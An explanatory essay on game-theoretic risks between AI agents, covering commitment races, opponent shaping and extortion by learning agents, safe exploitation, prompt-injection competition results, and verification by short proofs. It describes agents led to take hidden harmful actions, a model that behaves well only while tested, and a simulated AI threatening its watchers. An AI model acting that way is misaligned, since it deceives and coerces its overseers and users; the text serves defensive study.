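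A blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it binds itself before it looks at the other's commitment. Both sides can use that time to choose a reasonable demand and a measured punishment.

In the post's example, two agents divide a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they destroy 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The loss grows quickly with larger demands. If both demanded 60% and followed the corresponding rule, each would end up with only 20%.

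Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any opponent that committed itself without knowing about the exception, which seems harmless because the exception can't have encouraged that opponent. But if many agents add it, making an extreme demand without first looking at the other side's policy becomes advantageous again. The author also became less sure that an agent could think carefully about its commitment without imagining the other side so accurately that its threats would sway the agent.

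The point about time is a good answer to the idea that agents must commit within moments, but two patient agents may still settle on incompatible demands. Nesov's adjudicators would give both agents the same answer only if both had adopted the same procedure beforehand. These arguments are theoretical and don't show how often real agents would get into such races.

Asking for a short proof instead of reading the whole program doesn't remove the danger, because "Red goes straight whatever Blue does" is easy to prove. Blue is safer if it looks only for a proof that Red will swerve, and goes straight if it finds none. This is DupocBot's rule applied to Chicken, and it makes Blue respond to a proven threat just as it would to no proof at all. However, Blue does worse against a Red that is bound to go straight, getting 0 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving. The rule didn't have this drawback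 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting was already the best reply to a defector.

### Opponents that steer a learner

An agent that can't read its opponent's code may instead learn from the opponent's behaviour. The opponent can then choose its moves partly to influence what the agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

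V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ would raise the opponent's payoff fastest, and η is the size of the opponent's learning step. If the opponent is a naive learner, Δθ₂ is its next change to θ₂. This change depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can influence it by changing its own behaviour.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners usually learned to defect, while two LOLA learners discovered tit for tat and cooperated. A LOLA learner also earned more than a naive one, so the method can serve cooperation or exploitation. Its main weakness is that it assumes the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

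Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100 rounds and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its moves affected several of its opponent's updates. The table gives average payoffs per round, on scales different from those above.

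| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's opponent could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it did worse by learning than it would have done by ignoring the shaper. In the stag hunt, where interests largely coincide, shaping helped both players. The models could only name a move, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models that can talk to each other would be easier or harder to steer.

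An agent can be vulnerable even if nobody retrains it between games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many random strategies until it could work out what kind of opponent it faced and adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its adaptability to make it cooperate on unfair terms.

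However, when two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained against a mixture of random strategies and other learners also came to cooperate, but they ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing. Making an agent impossible to influence would therefore remove the danger of manipulation, but also one route to cooperation.

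### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

A learner can protect itself by limiting how much it would lose if its model of the opponent were wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value is the average payoff a player can secure against any opponent.

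Suppose two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The value of this game is 0, which the matching player can secure by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Now suppose the opponent has shown heads 80% of the time. Always showing heads would earn the matching player 0.6 per round if the pattern continued, but an opponent that had set this pattern as a trap could switch to tails and win 1 per round. Showing heads 60% of the time earns only 0.12 if the pattern continues, but limits the average loss to 0.2 if it doesn't.

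*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies how to take such risks in repeated zero-sum games. The amount a player can safely risk depends on the history of the match. If it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes, it can risk that gain without falling below the value of the game overall.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a direct check. Their agent models its opponent and uses the model to choose a new strategy. Before playing the strategy, the agent calculates the most any opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount is over a set limit. This calculation doesn't use the model, so if the model is wrong, even because the opponent deliberately misled the agent, the agent may win less but its expected loss can't exceed the limit. In tests on small versions of poker and a dice game, the agent stayed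 within a small tolerance of the limit in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang audited. A simpler method that used the same information about the opponent exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.6 in one of the games.

This is a good defence because the agent only has to verify a fact about itself. But Li and Huang's games were zero-sum and small enough for an exact calculation, and the guarantee is much less useful where cooperation matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most a player can guarantee itself is 0, by always defecting, and any cooperation puts that at risk. In Chicken, the most it can guarantee itself is 1, by always swerving, which is what a bullying opponent wants it to do.

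Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a compromise for games that aren't zero-sum. The agent decides how much risk it will tolerate, then balances the best reply to its prediction against its worst possible result. This limits the damage from a bad prediction, but someone still has to decide how much risk a chance of cooperation is worth.

An opponent cannot train a verifier to be more lenient if the verifier requires a valid proof for every deal and never changes its requirements. If the verifier instead relaxes its requirements for partners with a good record, an opponent could supply valid proofs for many small deals until the checks loosen, then cheat on a large one.

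### Instructions hidden in another agent's text

Prompt injection is a particular danger for a language model that inspects other agents, because it has to read their text. A comment that has no effect on what a program does can still change what the model concludes about the program or does next.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured the problem in a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models that were using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

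The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen in practice.

An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded more than 99% of the time with 100 attempts, so some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others.

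Results also depend on the agent's task. In February 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts to manipulate it in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Defences improved quickly over the following months. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in a browser test in May. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in July. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus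 4.8.

A perfect score on 129 scenarios is encouraging but doesn't establish soundness. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and an opponent won't choose its attacks at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Short proofs help more here than against threats or shaping. A proof checker applies fixed rules to symbols, so an instruction in ordinary language can at worst make it reject the proof. The checker could still have a bug that a carefully constructed file exploits, as the flaw in OpenVM's library showed, but a checker a few pages long is far easier to examine than a language model.

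An agent loses this protection if its language model reads the other agent's explanation and then decides which statement to check. Hidden instructions in the explanation could cause the model to accept a proof that "this program never deletes files" when the deal depends on a payment. The model should therefore be unable to change the statement or act without the checker's approval. Gopalakrishna's gateway works this way, since it accepts only rules that the governance team has signed.

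### Models that act as agents

A detailed model of a capable agent might itself behave like an agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this can happen whenever a powerful search covers a rich enough set of programs. The search may find a program that pursues a goal of its own, and keep it because it does well on the cases tested. The program might recognise the tests and behave well only until they end. Their example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproducing and produced people, who want many other things.

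The argument is about search in general, but it could also apply to an agent that tries to predict a rival. The most accurate model of a rival that makes plans may be a program that makes the same plans for the same reasons. If that program worked out that it was running inside someone else's predictor, it could choose its answers to influence the predictor's owner rather than to be accurate.

In the fictional example that opens the 2025 post on commitment races, a future civilisation simulates a hostile AI for research. The simulated AI realises that someone may be watching and threatens to torture its watchers one day unless they serve its goals. The watchers inspect its code, find that it would carry out the threat, and obey. Their simulation has also exposed them to the kind of threat that works in the game of Chicken.

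This danger is highly speculative. Demski and Garrabrant report no experiment, and the model would have to reproduce the rival's planning and not just its usual behaviour, work out where it was running, and have enough influence on the modeller to make manipulation worthwhile. The modeller can limit that influence. The ε-program, for example, runs a copy of its opponent but uses only one word of the result, "cooperate" or "defect". If the sandbox is secure, a hostile copy can only give a misleading answer.

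Testing the model for longer isn't a reliable remedy. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length. So there is no general formula for how many 1s a tester must see to rule out a later 0.

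Checking a short proof avoids almost all of the danger of manipulation, because the verifier never runs the other agent or a model of it. A powerful search for a proof could still create the problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe, so the verifier is safer leaving the search to the prover.

### Who chooses what to prove

Even a sound checker can't protect a verifier that draws the wrong conclusion from a true statement. Demski and Garrabrant give the five-and-ten problem as an example. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so earns more. Otherwise it takes the $10.

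If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." If this is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent ends up with $5 instead of $10 by acting on a valid proof.

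Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about what its choices would earn, whichever choice the proof favours. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it searches. If it relied on a counterpart for proofs, the counterpart could influence that choice by deciding which valid proof to send first. DupocBot avoids this problem because it looks for a proof about its opponent's move, not about the results of its own.

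A verifier can prevent much of this manipulation by writing the statement itself, as Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock does, and ignoring proofs of anything else. It should also choose the statement before the counterpart can influence the choice. But a verifier that chooses early knows less about what the counterpart could do, and may leave out the condition that matters most.
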